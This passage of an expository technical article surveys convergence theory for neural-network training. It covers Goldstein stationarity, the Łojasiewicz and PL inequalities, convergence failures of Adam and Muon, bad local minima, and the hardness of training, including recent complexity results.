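An efficient finite-time version is impossible without further assumptions, even for a weaker goal. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2021) shows that merely getting within a fixed distance of a point where the generalised gradient is small can take a number of steps exponential in the number of parameters, even for randomised algorithms. The function used in the proof looks like a bowl almost everywhere, but a narrow channel leads from near its bottom to a flat region where the stationary points are. In high dimensions the channel takes up so little of the space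 that an algorithm is very unlikely to find it. Replacing the loss with a smooth approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the paper also proves that any efficient way of smoothing must, in the worst case, give a smoothness constant that grows with the number of parameters.

A still weaker goal, (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationarity, is achievable. A point meets it if some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ has norm at most ε. The bouncing run on |θ| meets it with δ = 0.1, because slopes of −1 and 1 both occur within that distance. If a point does not meet it, moving a distance δ against the shortest such average lowers the loss by at least δε, so this can happen at most (L_0 − L*)/(δε) times. Finding each direction takes about 1/ε² gradients, so the total is proportional to 1/(δε³). Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex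 Optimization*, proves that this rate is the best possible, even with exact gradients.

The algorithm must also use randomness. In *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, Ding and Yuan (2026) prove that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries when δ and ε are small. In one of their examples, the function has 100 parameters, slopes of at most 1 and an initial gap of at most 1, and a deterministic algorithm can need more than 10²⁶ queries for δ = ½ and ε = ⅛.

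It is less clear how useful a Goldstein point is. The gradients near it may all be large but cancel one another, and Kornowski and Shamir note that some of these points don't resemble stationary points in any intuitive sense. A looser variant of the Goldstein point appears in analyses of Adam, an adaptive optimiser that engineers use in place of plain SGD.

### When the parameters settle

Even if the gradient goes to zero, the parameters may not converge to a single point. On some smooth losses, gradient descent circles a ring of stationary points forever, moving more and more slowly. This can't happen if the loss is analytic and the parameters stay bounded. The loss is analytic if the network's activation functions and error measure are analytic, as with sigmoid activations and squared error.

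The reason is an inequality due to the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz. Near any stationary point θ̄ of an analytic loss, there are constants m > 0 and a between 0 and 1 (but less than 1) such that

‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ m|L(θ) − L(θ̄)|^a

So the gradient can't become tiny while the loss is still well above its value at θ̄. In continuous time, the parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖ and the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖². Write g for L(θ) − L(θ̄). The quantity g^(1−a) then falls at rate (1 − a)‖∇L‖²/g^a, which by the inequality is at least (1 − a)m times the speed. The distance left to travel is therefore at most

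g^(1−a)/(m(1 − a))

A bounded run must come arbitrarily close to some point again and again, and by the theory above that point is stationary. Once the run is close enough, the distance left to travel is too short for it to leave the neighbourhood, so it converges. A similar argument works for gradient descent with small steps.

The exponent a also determines the speed of convergence. Lee and colleagues show that the distance to the limit shrinks exponentially if a is at most ½. If a is larger, the distance after k steps shrinks like 1/k^((1−a)/(2a−1)). The loss θ⁴ has a = ¾, so halving the distance takes four times as many steps. The PL inequality is the case a = ½ with L* in place of L(θ̄). It is much stronger because it holds over a whole region and rules out every stationary point there that is not a global minimum.

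Some losses with kinks satisfy a generalised form of the inequality. Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2023) use it in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* to prove that, for certain ReLU networks, every run of continuous-time gradient descent that does not diverge converges to a stationary point. They assume that the target function and the input density are both piecewise polynomial.

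The inequality gives no usable number of steps before training, because nobody yet knows m, a or the size of the neighbourhood. These results also require the parameters to stay bounded, and they don't for a classifier whose weights keep growing as its cross-entropy approaches zero.

### What a certifier learns from a small gradient

A measured gradient norm and a limit on the distance to a global minimum together bound the optimality gap if the loss is convex, but they don't bound it without convexity. The descent lemma still ensures that the loss ends no higher than it started, but this holds whether or not the gradient ever becomes small.

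Training can leave a ReLU network with just one weight, θ, at a stationary point whose loss is far above the minimum. If the only training example has input 1 and correct answer M > 0, the loss is (M − max(θ, 0))². When θ starts below zero, the network outputs zero and the gradient is zero, so training never changes θ. This happens for half of all starts drawn symmetrically around zero. These starting points pass any stationarity test, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there, but the loss is M² when it could be zero, and M can be as large as we like.

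## Do the proofs cover Adam, Muon and the other optimisers in use?

The theorems so far are about gradient descent and SGD, but developers train most large models with optimisers that rescale the gradient before using it. Proofs exist for these optimisers too, but nearly all the proofs guarantee only a small gradient. Rescaling can also change where a run ends up, even if the loss is convex, which is a problem SGD doesn't have.

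### How Adam and Muon work

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages the recent gradients g, and the other, v, averages their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + c)

The averaging parameters β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to the smoothness constant β. The constant c, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes a weight's steps depend much less on how large its gradients are. AdamW adds weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step.

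Muon works on whole matrices of weights. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix and then evens out M's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. To do this, it divides M by its norm to get X, whose singular values are at most 1, and repeats the following step (a Newton–Schulz iteration) five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

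If M has singular values 100 and 1, those of X start at about 1 and 0.01 and both end at about 0.70. The step in the weak direction is then as large as the step in the strong one.

Heilman and Mohanty (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that developers used Adam for GPT-3 and AdamW for Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Muon dates only from 2024. Do, Dereich and Jentzen (2026) report in *On MUON optimization* that the highest-scoring language models with a disclosed optimiser all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and that Muon and its variants are already more common than AdamW. According to PyTorch, which develops a popular training library, models trained with Muon or its variants include Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, and GLM-5, with 744 billion.

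Many runs use more than one optimiser. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon for most of its modules and AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head and the normalisation weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes that model's successor, which was trained with a third update rule for the embeddings and prediction head. A theorem about such a run would have to cover all of its update rules at once.

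### Missing the minimum of a convex loss

The 2014 paper that introduced Adam, by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, included a convergence proof for convex losses. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof was wrong and constructed a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the optimum.

Heilman and Mohanty give a simpler example of the same kind. It has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss at each step is a straight line whose slope repeats the pattern 2 + δ, −1, −1, where δ is a small positive number. The slopes in each cycle add up to δ, so the average loss is lowest at x = −1, and SGD with slowly shrinking steps goes there. If β₁ and β₂ are zero, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign, so in each cycle it takes one step left and two steps right of nearly the same length. It ends up at x = 1, where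 the average loss is highest.

Averaging weakens this effect but does not remove it. Heilman and Mohanty prove that for any β₁ and β₂ below 1, some δ makes Adam drift to the wrong end, and that AdamW and Muon can fail in the same way. The 2018 example needed β₁ < √β₂, which common settings satisfy. But the damage may be slight. At GPT-3's settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, their formulas require δ to be below about 0.003, and the average loss then ends less than 0.002 above its minimum.

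Later researchers proved that Adam converges if one chooses β₁ and β₂ to suit the problem. This is consistent with the counterexamples, which are constructed for values of β₁ and β₂ fixed in advance. But the proof doesn't help a developer who uses the usual values without knowing whether they suit the problem. Reddi, Kale and Kumar also proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. It has better guarantees on convex problems, but Adam is still more widely used.

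Random data can cause the same bias. Suppose 90% of the examples are 0 and 10% are 1, and the loss is the squared distance from θ to the example. The minimum is at the mean, 0.1. With one example per step and no averaging, Adam again uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves toward the median, 0. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the data take two values, Adam converges to the minimum at every batch size if and only if the two values are equally likely. This holds even with step sizes that shrink to zero. Do and colleagues prove that Muon misses the minimum of this loss for almost every batch size when the data are skewed.

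For strongly convex losses, the bias shrinks as the batch size M grows. If the parameters stay bounded and the batches are large enough, Adam's remaining distance from the minimum is at most a constant times (1 − β₂)/M. Muon's mean squared distance is at most a constant times 1/M. SGD does not have this bias, so if a certificate relied on a proof that SGD converges on a convex loss, that proof would no longer support it after a switch to Adam.

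### Steep losses and heavy-tailed noise

Shrinking large gradients also has an advantage, because it allows proofs under weaker assumptions. The descent lemma needs a smoothness constant β, and many losses don't have one. For θ⁴, for example, the curvature is 12θ², which has no upper limit. Relaxed smoothness lets the curvature grow with the gradient norm:

‖∇²L(θ)‖ ≤ K₀ + K₁‖∇L(θ)‖

The loss θ⁴ satisfies this with K₀ = 12 and K₁ = 3. A safe step size is then roughly 1/(K₀ + K₁‖∇L‖), so steps must be smaller where the gradient is larger. Gradient clipping has a similar effect, because it scales any gradient with norm above a threshold τ down to norm τ. GPT-3 and Llama 2 were both trained with τ = 1.

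Gradient descent on θ⁴ with η = 0.01 jumps from θ = 10 to −30, then to 1,050, and diverges. With the gradient clipped at 1, θ moves 0.01 per step until it reaches about 0.63, where the gradient falls below the threshold and the method continues as ordinary gradient descent.

Adam's division by √v limits its steps in a similar way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes an analysis of Adam's convergence speed under this kind of assumption. Such analyses usually guarantee stationarity. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) points out that one such proof also needs β₁ to approach 1 during training or to depend on the step size, whereas developers usually keep it fixed.

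Relaxed smoothness still doesn't cover the two-weight network. At the weights (100, 1/100) the gradient is zero but the curvature is about 10,000. The curvature grows without limit further along the curve ab = 1, so no K₀ and K₁ can work unless the weights stay bounded.

Clipping also helps with heavy-tailed noise, where very large errors in the sampled gradient are common enough that its variance may be infinite. Proofs usually assume instead that the average of ‖noise‖^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. The standard SGD proof then fails because the average squared step may be infinite. Clipping limits each step to ητ, but it also biases the gradient when the noise is lopsided, much as Adam's rescaling does. To remove the bias, the proof has to raise τ as the planned run gets longer. Balancing the two effects gives a number of steps proportional to

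1/ε^((3p−2)/(p−1))

for a gradient norm of ε. This is the familiar 1/ε⁴ at p = 2, but 1/ε⁵ at p = 1.5. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means 10 billion steps instead of 100 million. A threshold fixed at 1, as in GPT-3, doesn't meet the proof's requirement.

Sayantan Choudhury and colleagues analyse a version of Muon under heavy-tailed noise. Li and Tan (2026) compare existing Muon proofs in *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* and classify that result as a bound on the smallest gradient in the run.

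### Rates for AdamW and Muon

Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm*, assume a smoothness constant β and gradient noise with variance at most σ², as Ghadimi and Lan did for SGD. Write Δ for the starting gap L_0 − L*. For a network with d parameters, they add up the absolute values of the gradient's components and prove that the expected sum, averaged over T steps, is at most

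10√d(σ²βΔ)^(1/4)/T^(1/4) + 66√(dβΔ/T)

The sum can be up to √d times the ordinary gradient norm, and in the experiments it was about that large. When it is that large, AdamW needs about 1/ε⁴ steps, like SGD.

One of those experiments trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 50,000 steps. With β = 100, Δ = 10 and σ² = 1, the implied bound on the ordinary norm is no better than about 13. Reducing the first term alone to 0.1 would take 100 billion steps. The proof also requires a step size of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, whereas BERT's developers used 10⁻⁴. At the required step size, no weight could move more than about 0.003 during the whole run. Li and colleagues themselves call the required step size and averaging parameters impractical.

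With exact gradients and a weight decay coefficient of λ, AdamW can converge only to a stationary point of a constrained problem in which no weight can exceed 1/λ in size. With noisy gradients, it may not reach such a point. In a one-parameter example from Li and colleagues, the minimum is at 5, well inside the bound, but AdamW misses it when λ is 0.001 or more.

For Muon, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergence of Practical Muon* that the average gradient norm falls as 1/T^(1/4), with no factor of √d. Their proof covers weight decay and the Newton–Schulz coefficients that developers use. It requires only that the processed matrix points partly along M and has limited size, so the singular values don't have to reach 1. The processed matrix's inner product with M is at least about 0.7 times M's norm, and its own norm is at most the smaller of 1.2√r and 485, where r is the length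 of the matrix's shorter side.

These limits make the constant in the bound large. For r = 4,096, the constant is about 750. With the same β, Δ and σ², and the roughly 176,000 steps that Wang and colleagues report for the language model Moonlight, the bound is about 200. But smoothness alone limits the starting gradient norm to √(2βΔ), or about 45. The theorem shows how the gradient scales with the length of the run, but gives no useful number for a run like this.

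Averages can hide large gradients late in training, so Li and Tan study the gradient at the latest step. They show that Muon can cycle forever if nothing prevents division by zero. Without that safeguard, it moves a fixed distance on the loss ½w² whatever the gradient, so it can jump back and forth across the minimum, as gradient descent does on |θ|. If a small constant is added to the denominator, the gradient goes to zero with exact gradients and a small enough step size. For a constant of 10⁻⁷, momentum of 0.95 and β = 100, their condition allows a step size of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, though they note that the condition can be conservative. A fixed step size and fixed momentum can fail when gradients are sampled, so the theorem for that case uses a shrinking step size and a momentum parameter that rises towards 1.

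Both Muon results assume a single weight matrix and a smooth loss. *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) proves that without smoothness, Muon can fail to converge even on convex losses with bounded slopes, whatever the step-size schedule. Error feedback, which carries the discarded part of each update into the next one, restores convergence, but it made Muon perform worse on CIFAR-10 and on a small language model.

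### When Adam's parameters converge

In July 2026, Ibragimov and Jentzen proved that the parameters themselves converge for Adam and ten related methods, including momentum, RMSprop and AMSGrad, but not AdamW or Muon. Their network result covers fully connected networks with squared error and an analytic activation function, such as softplus or GELU. It requires exact gradients over the whole training set and parameters that stay bounded. The step size at step n must stay within constant factors of 1/n^ν, with ¾ < ν ≤ 1. Under these conditions, Adam's parameters converge to a stationary point θ̄ and the loss converges to L(θ̄), which may be well above L*.

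The proof extends the Łojasiewicz argument for gradient descent. If the parameters are bounded, so are the gradients, and the factor 1/(√v + c) stays between two positive numbers. Adam therefore acts like gradient descent with a varying but bounded step size for each weight. Because the steps shrink, the momentum stays close to the current gradient.

The theorem also gives a convergence rate. After n steps, the loss differs from L(θ̄) by at most a constant divided by 1 + 1/2^ν + … + 1/n^ν. For ν = 0.8, this sum is only about 75 after a million steps. The constant can depend on the entire run and has no stated upper bound, so nobody can use the theorem to decide in advance how long to train.

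With sampled gradients, the step sizes have to shrink unless the batches keep growing. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2024) proves that with bounded batch sizes and step sizes that don't go to zero, Adam's parameters do not converge in mean square to any point, even a random one. The result holds for a simple quadratic loss and for deep networks with squared error and smooth activations, provided the lowest achievable expected loss is above zero. In that case no parameter setting fits all the data, so the sampled gradients keep moving the parameters. Plain SGD also fails to converge on the quadratic.

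GPT-3 and Llama 2 ended training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak. Neither theorem establishes where a finite run like this ends, but the noise that prevents convergence was still present at the last step. Dereich and colleagues cite a weaker result for Adam with a constant step size. In the long run, the expected fraction of steps spent more than any fixed distance from the stationary points goes to zero as the step size does. This result covers most of a long run, but a certificate has to cover the one set of parameters that the developer keeps.

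## Why is there no guarantee for every network and dataset?

A certificate that relies on a low training loss needs training to bring the loss close to L*, and convergence to a stationary point does not ensure this. No theorem can guarantee a loss close to L* for every network, dataset and starting point, because some starting points lead to poor local minima. Replacing gradient descent with a better algorithm would not remove the problem, because finding the global minimum is computationally hard in the worst case. For some tasks that a small network could perform perfectly, no known efficient method finds that network from examples.

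### Local minima at every width

The one-weight ReLU network described earlier gets stuck because its only neuron is dead, meaning it outputs zero on every training example. Wider networks can get stuck even when all their neurons are active.

Take three training examples with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 1, 0 and 1, and use the average squared error as the loss. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and outputs

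c + Σ a_j max(0, w_j x + b_j)

Two neurons can fit the data exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so L* = 0. If every w_j is 0 and every b_j is 1, c and the a_j can be chosen so that the output is always ⅔. Every neuron is then active on all three examples and stays active after any small enough change to the weights, so near this point the network's output on the data is a straight-line function of x. The best straight line for these examples is the constant ⅔, which has a loss of 2/9. No small change can reduce the loss, so this point is a local minimum, and it exists for any network with two or more neurons.

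In 2019, Chulhee Yun, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie proved a general version in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*. A network with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU neurons has infinitely many bad local minima if the inputs are distinct and no linear function fits the labels exactly. Almost every real dataset meets these conditions. The loss at these minima equals that of linear regression, which may be far above L*.

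But engineers start from random weights, and a wide network is unlikely to start in such a region. In the example, the network is a straight line on the data if every neuron's kink lies outside the range from −1 to 1. If each w_j and b_j is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, this happens with probability ½ for one neuron, 1/1,024 for ten and less than 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. Training could still move the kinks out of the range, so this calculation doesn't prove that wide networks succeed.

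Random starts lead to bad minima in some networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir generated labels with a network of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. They then trained a second network of the same size to match it on normally distributed inputs. The second network could fit the labels perfectly by copying the first, but they proved with computer assistance that for k between 6 and 20, the loss also has local minima that are not global. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in one of these minima, and did so more often as the networks grew. Giving the second network a few extra neurons made this much rarer.

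### Dead neurons in SGD and Adam

Training many ReLU networks from a random start will almost certainly not reach a global minimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and squared error, trained with methods including SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) extends the result to deep ReLU networks trained on a finite dataset. The probability of missing every global minimum approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper.

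Dead neurons explain the effect of width. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the weight w and bias b of each first-layer neuron are independent standard normal draws. A neuron is dead for every input if b < 0 and w + b < 0, which has probability ⅜. Neither SGD nor Adam can revive it, because its gradient stays zero. With ten neurons, the chance that at least one starts dead is 1 − (⅝)¹⁰, about 99%. If the lowest possible loss requires all ten neurons, training can't reach that loss. In very deep networks, a whole layer can start dead, and then the output doesn't depend on the input.

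The argument works only if losing a neuron raises the lowest loss the network can reach, so it does not apply when the network could fit every example with fewer neurons. Even when it does apply, a network that loses a few hundred of its thousand neurons may end up with a loss only slightly above L*. Jentzen and Riekert do not rule out that SGD finds good local minima of this kind. A certificate that assumes training reaches a global minimum therefore often rests on a false premise, but the weaker premise that training gets within 0.01 of the minimum loss may still be true.

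### The hardness of finding the minimum

Another efficient algorithm is very unlikely to succeed where gradient descent fails and find the global minimum for every network and dataset, because the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, which is written P ≠ NP.

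In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training is NP-hard for a network of three neurons, two hidden and one output. Their neurons were threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. Later papers often cited this result for ReLU networks too, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues could not see how to derive the ReLU case from it and proved that case separately in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020). They showed that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard. If some choice of weights fits the data perfectly, the single-neuron problem becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. But with two or more neurons, finding the weights is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

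Those proofs use inputs with many dimensions. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, show that two dimensions are enough if the number of neurons can grow. They translate a logic puzzle into a dataset. Four ReLUs can form a "levee", a function on the plane that is 1 along a straight stripe, 0 further away and sloping in between. With t measuring the position across the stripe, the levee is

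max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2)

Froese and Hertrich place data points so that a levee can fit them only if its stripe runs in one of a few directions. Each direction stands for one choice in the puzzle. A network with the given number of neurons can fit the whole dataset exactly if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so an efficient training algorithm would also solve the puzzle efficiently.

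Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help. When the lowest possible loss is zero, any loss within a fixed factor of it is also zero, so these proofs rule out every multiplicative approximation. An additive error is more manageable. If the inputs and weights are bounded, Goel and colleagues can train k neurons to within ε of the minimum loss in time polynomial in the amount of data but exponential in k⁵/ε². Exact methods are slow even for tiny networks. The best one that Froese and Hertrich cite takes time proportional to 2^k × n^(dk) for n examples in d dimensions, which is more than 10¹⁰¹ for 100 examples, 10 dimensions and 5 neurons.

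The hardness also limits what a developer can certify after training. To bound the optimality gap of a finished run, the developer needs a lower bound on L*. A method that efficiently computed L* for every network and dataset would also decide whether a perfect fit exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

For some networks the problem is probably harder than everything in NP. The class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that are no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, prove that training is among the hardest problems in this class. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), their proof requires the freedom to choose which neurons are connected, and it works even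 when the activation function is the identity. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, prove the same for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. They also show that some datasets of rational numbers can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights, which may be roots of polynomials of arbitrarily high degree. A computer that stores weights to a fixed number of digits cannot represent such a minimum exactly.

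All of this assumes the network is small relative to the data. With at least as many hidden ReLUs as examples, a perfect fit always exists and is easy to find, provided identical inputs have identical labels. One method is to sort the examples along a direction in which no two distinct inputs coincide, and give each example a neuron that switches on just before it. The slopes are then set in order, so that each neuron corrects the error on its own example without affecting the earlier ones.

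### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time training if P ≠ NP, but it doesn't give a specific lower bound on training time. To get such bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables or their negations.

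In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that ETH is false. Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

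The NP-hardness and ∃ℝ-completeness results are unaffected, because their proofs translate one problem into another and assume nothing about how long 3-SAT takes. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The lower bounds on training time that relied on ETH or similar assumptions need more care.

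Goel and colleagues had two such bounds, both for networks with bounded weights. In one, for two or more ReLUs when a perfect fit exists, getting within ε of the minimum takes time exponential in roughly 1/ε. The proof assumes Gap-ETH, the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the conditions. An algorithm that decides satisfiability can also make this distinction, so Gap-ETH is false too.

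Under the other bound, the exponent must grow like 1/ε² for a single ReLU without a perfect fit. The proof assumes that finding unusually dense subgraphs takes exponential time, even approximately and even in graphs whose N vertices each have a bounded number of edges. This assumption also fails. Such a graph has at most a constant times N edges, so a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to N can encode counting the edges inside a chosen set of vertices and comparing the count with a target. The new algorithm solves that formula in less than exponential time. Goel and colleagues had used this bound to argue that finding the best ReLU is harder than finding some other function that predicts as well, so that argument is now unsupported too.

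Assuming ETH, Froese and Hertrich also ruled out algorithms that fit four ReLUs perfectly and whose dependence on the number of examples is n^(o(d)), where the exponent grows more slowly than the dimension d. That bound is now unsupported. Their reduction still shows that the problem is W[1]-hard, so the exponent of n must grow with d unless a widely held conjecture (FPT ≠ W[1]) is false. This conjecture used to follow from ETH, but now it must be assumed separately.

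A bound may still be true after the assumption behind it fails, as Fortnow points out. Many bounds also hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, which for 3-SAT rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) but not the new algorithm's running time. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show how to convert reductions from 3-SAT into lower bounds under this hypothesis, including reductions that start from a gap between satisfiable and far-from-satisfiable formulas. Goel and colleagues' bound for perfectly fittable data starts from such a gap, so a version with (1/ε)^0.99 in place of 1/ε probably still holds. However, Brunner and colleagues do not derive any result on network training, and their method does not directly give bounds of the form n^(o(d)).

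None of this gives developers a faster way to train, because the reductions turn logic puzzles into training problems, not training problems into puzzles that a faster solver could handle. OpenAI's algorithm isn't practical for solving the puzzles either. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants in its proof for formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable. They found that the proven running time beats trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and conditions takes more than a billion binary digits to write.

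### Tasks that gradients cannot reveal

A wide network can fit its training examples and still fail on new data, even when a small network could do the task perfectly. The standard example is parity, where each input is a string of n bits and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1, and −1 otherwise. A network with n hidden ReLUs can compute this exactly, because the label depends only on the number of ones in the subset and alternates between −1 and 1 as that number rises.

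In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed why gradient descent can't find this network. Write p(x) for the network's output, h(x) for the label and E for the average over all inputs. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)]

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. There are 2^n possible subsets, and the average product of any two different parity functions is zero, so they act like perpendicular directions. The squared lengths of a vector's components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its own squared length. Averaged over all possible subsets, the squared size of the second term is therefore at most

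E[‖∇p(x)‖²] / 2^n

For n = 50, the informative term is typically about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the size of ∇p(x), a ratio smaller than the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Estimating the term from samples would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ examples, or about 10¹⁵. The gradient is practically the same whichever subset is correct, so it can't guide training towards the correct one.

The difficulty depends heavily on the size of the hidden subset. If the learner knows that the subset contains only three of the 50 bits, there are 19,600 possibilities, and the informative term can be about 0.7% of the size of ∇p(x), which is large enough for training to detect. A different algorithm can also learn parity easily by treating each example as a linear equation in the unknown subset, and a little over 50 examples usually determine the answer. That method fails when some of the labels are wrong, and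 nobody knows an efficient replacement. Goel and colleagues cite a related result that an efficient method of learning a single ReLU with large weights, even one that could output any kind of predictor, would also learn small parities from noisy labels.

Cryptography provides tasks that no efficient algorithm should be able to learn. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) explains that, by this definition, no polynomial-time learner can predict the function, however many examples it sees in that time. Yet a network of moderate size can compute the function, since a few ReLUs can imitate each logic gate. If pseudorandom functions exist, then no efficient training method, whatever the architecture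 or width, can guarantee good predictions on every task that a moderate-sized network could perform.

NP-hardness has been much less useful for results of this kind, because it usually concerns finding weights for a particular network, and a learner may succeed with a different one. Blanc and colleagues avoid this limitation by also restricting the number of examples. They construct tasks with n-bit inputs that a fast algorithm can learn from a number of examples proportional to n. With only about log n examples, learning is still possible in principle but takes more than polynomial time, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. A stronger version of the result, in which any learner that uses fewer than a certain fraction of n examples needs exponential time, assumed a randomised form of ETH, so it lost its support in October 2026.

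### Conditions that a guarantee has to name

These are all worst cases. The NP-hard datasets encode logic puzzles, and photographs or text are unlikely to contain a random parity of 50 bits. Wide networks that start from suitable random weights often reach almost zero training loss on natural data, and proofs show that gradient descent will do so for some of these networks.

Such proofs need assumptions that exclude the bad cases. A guarantee about the training loss needs a condition on the starting weights, because the all-active minimum in the three-point example exists at every width. It also needs a condition on the width or the data, such as more neurons than examples or labels that a single ReLU can fit, because otherwise it would imply an efficient solution to an NP-hard problem. If the guarantee extends to new data, extra width is no longer enough, and the assumptions must restrict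 the task to rule out hidden parities and pseudorandom functions. A developer who relies on the guarantee has to show that their network, dataset and initialisation meet these conditions.

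## When does gradient descent provably reach zero training loss?

If the gradient stays large relative to the loss, gradient descent can't stall above the minimum, even when the loss isn't convex. The precise form of this condition is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. Most proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss on a network show that the inequality holds near the starting weights and that the weights stay in that region throughout training.

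### The PL inequality

A loss satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ > 0 if

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(θ) − L*)

The convergence proof takes three lines. For a step size η ≤ 1/β, the descent lemma gives the first line. The PL inequality turns it into the second, and applying the second T times gives the third:

L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≤ L(θ_t) − L* − (η/2)‖∇L(θ_t)‖²

L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≤ (1 − ημ)(L(θ_t) − L*)

L(θ_T) − L* ≤ (1 − ημ)^T (L(θ_0) − L*)

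With η = 0.01 and μ = 0.01, a gap of 10 shrinks to less than 0.0005 in 100,000 steps. Theorists call this exponential decay "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the bound decreases linearly with the number of steps.

The inequality also limits how far the parameters travel, so it doesn't have to hold everywhere. Suppose the loss is never negative and ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL at every point within distance R of the start. The earlier Łojasiewicz argument, with exponent ½ and zero in place of L(θ̄), then shows that the continuous-time path is no longer than √(2L(θ_0)/μ). If R is larger than this, the parameters never leave the region, and they converge to a point where the loss is zero. Chatterjee (2026) proves this in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* and extends it to gradient descent with small enough steps. The proof shows that a zero-loss point exists within distance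 R, so the theorem doesn't need to assume one.

In the two-weight network, with loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient satisfies

‖∇L‖² = 2(a² + b²)L

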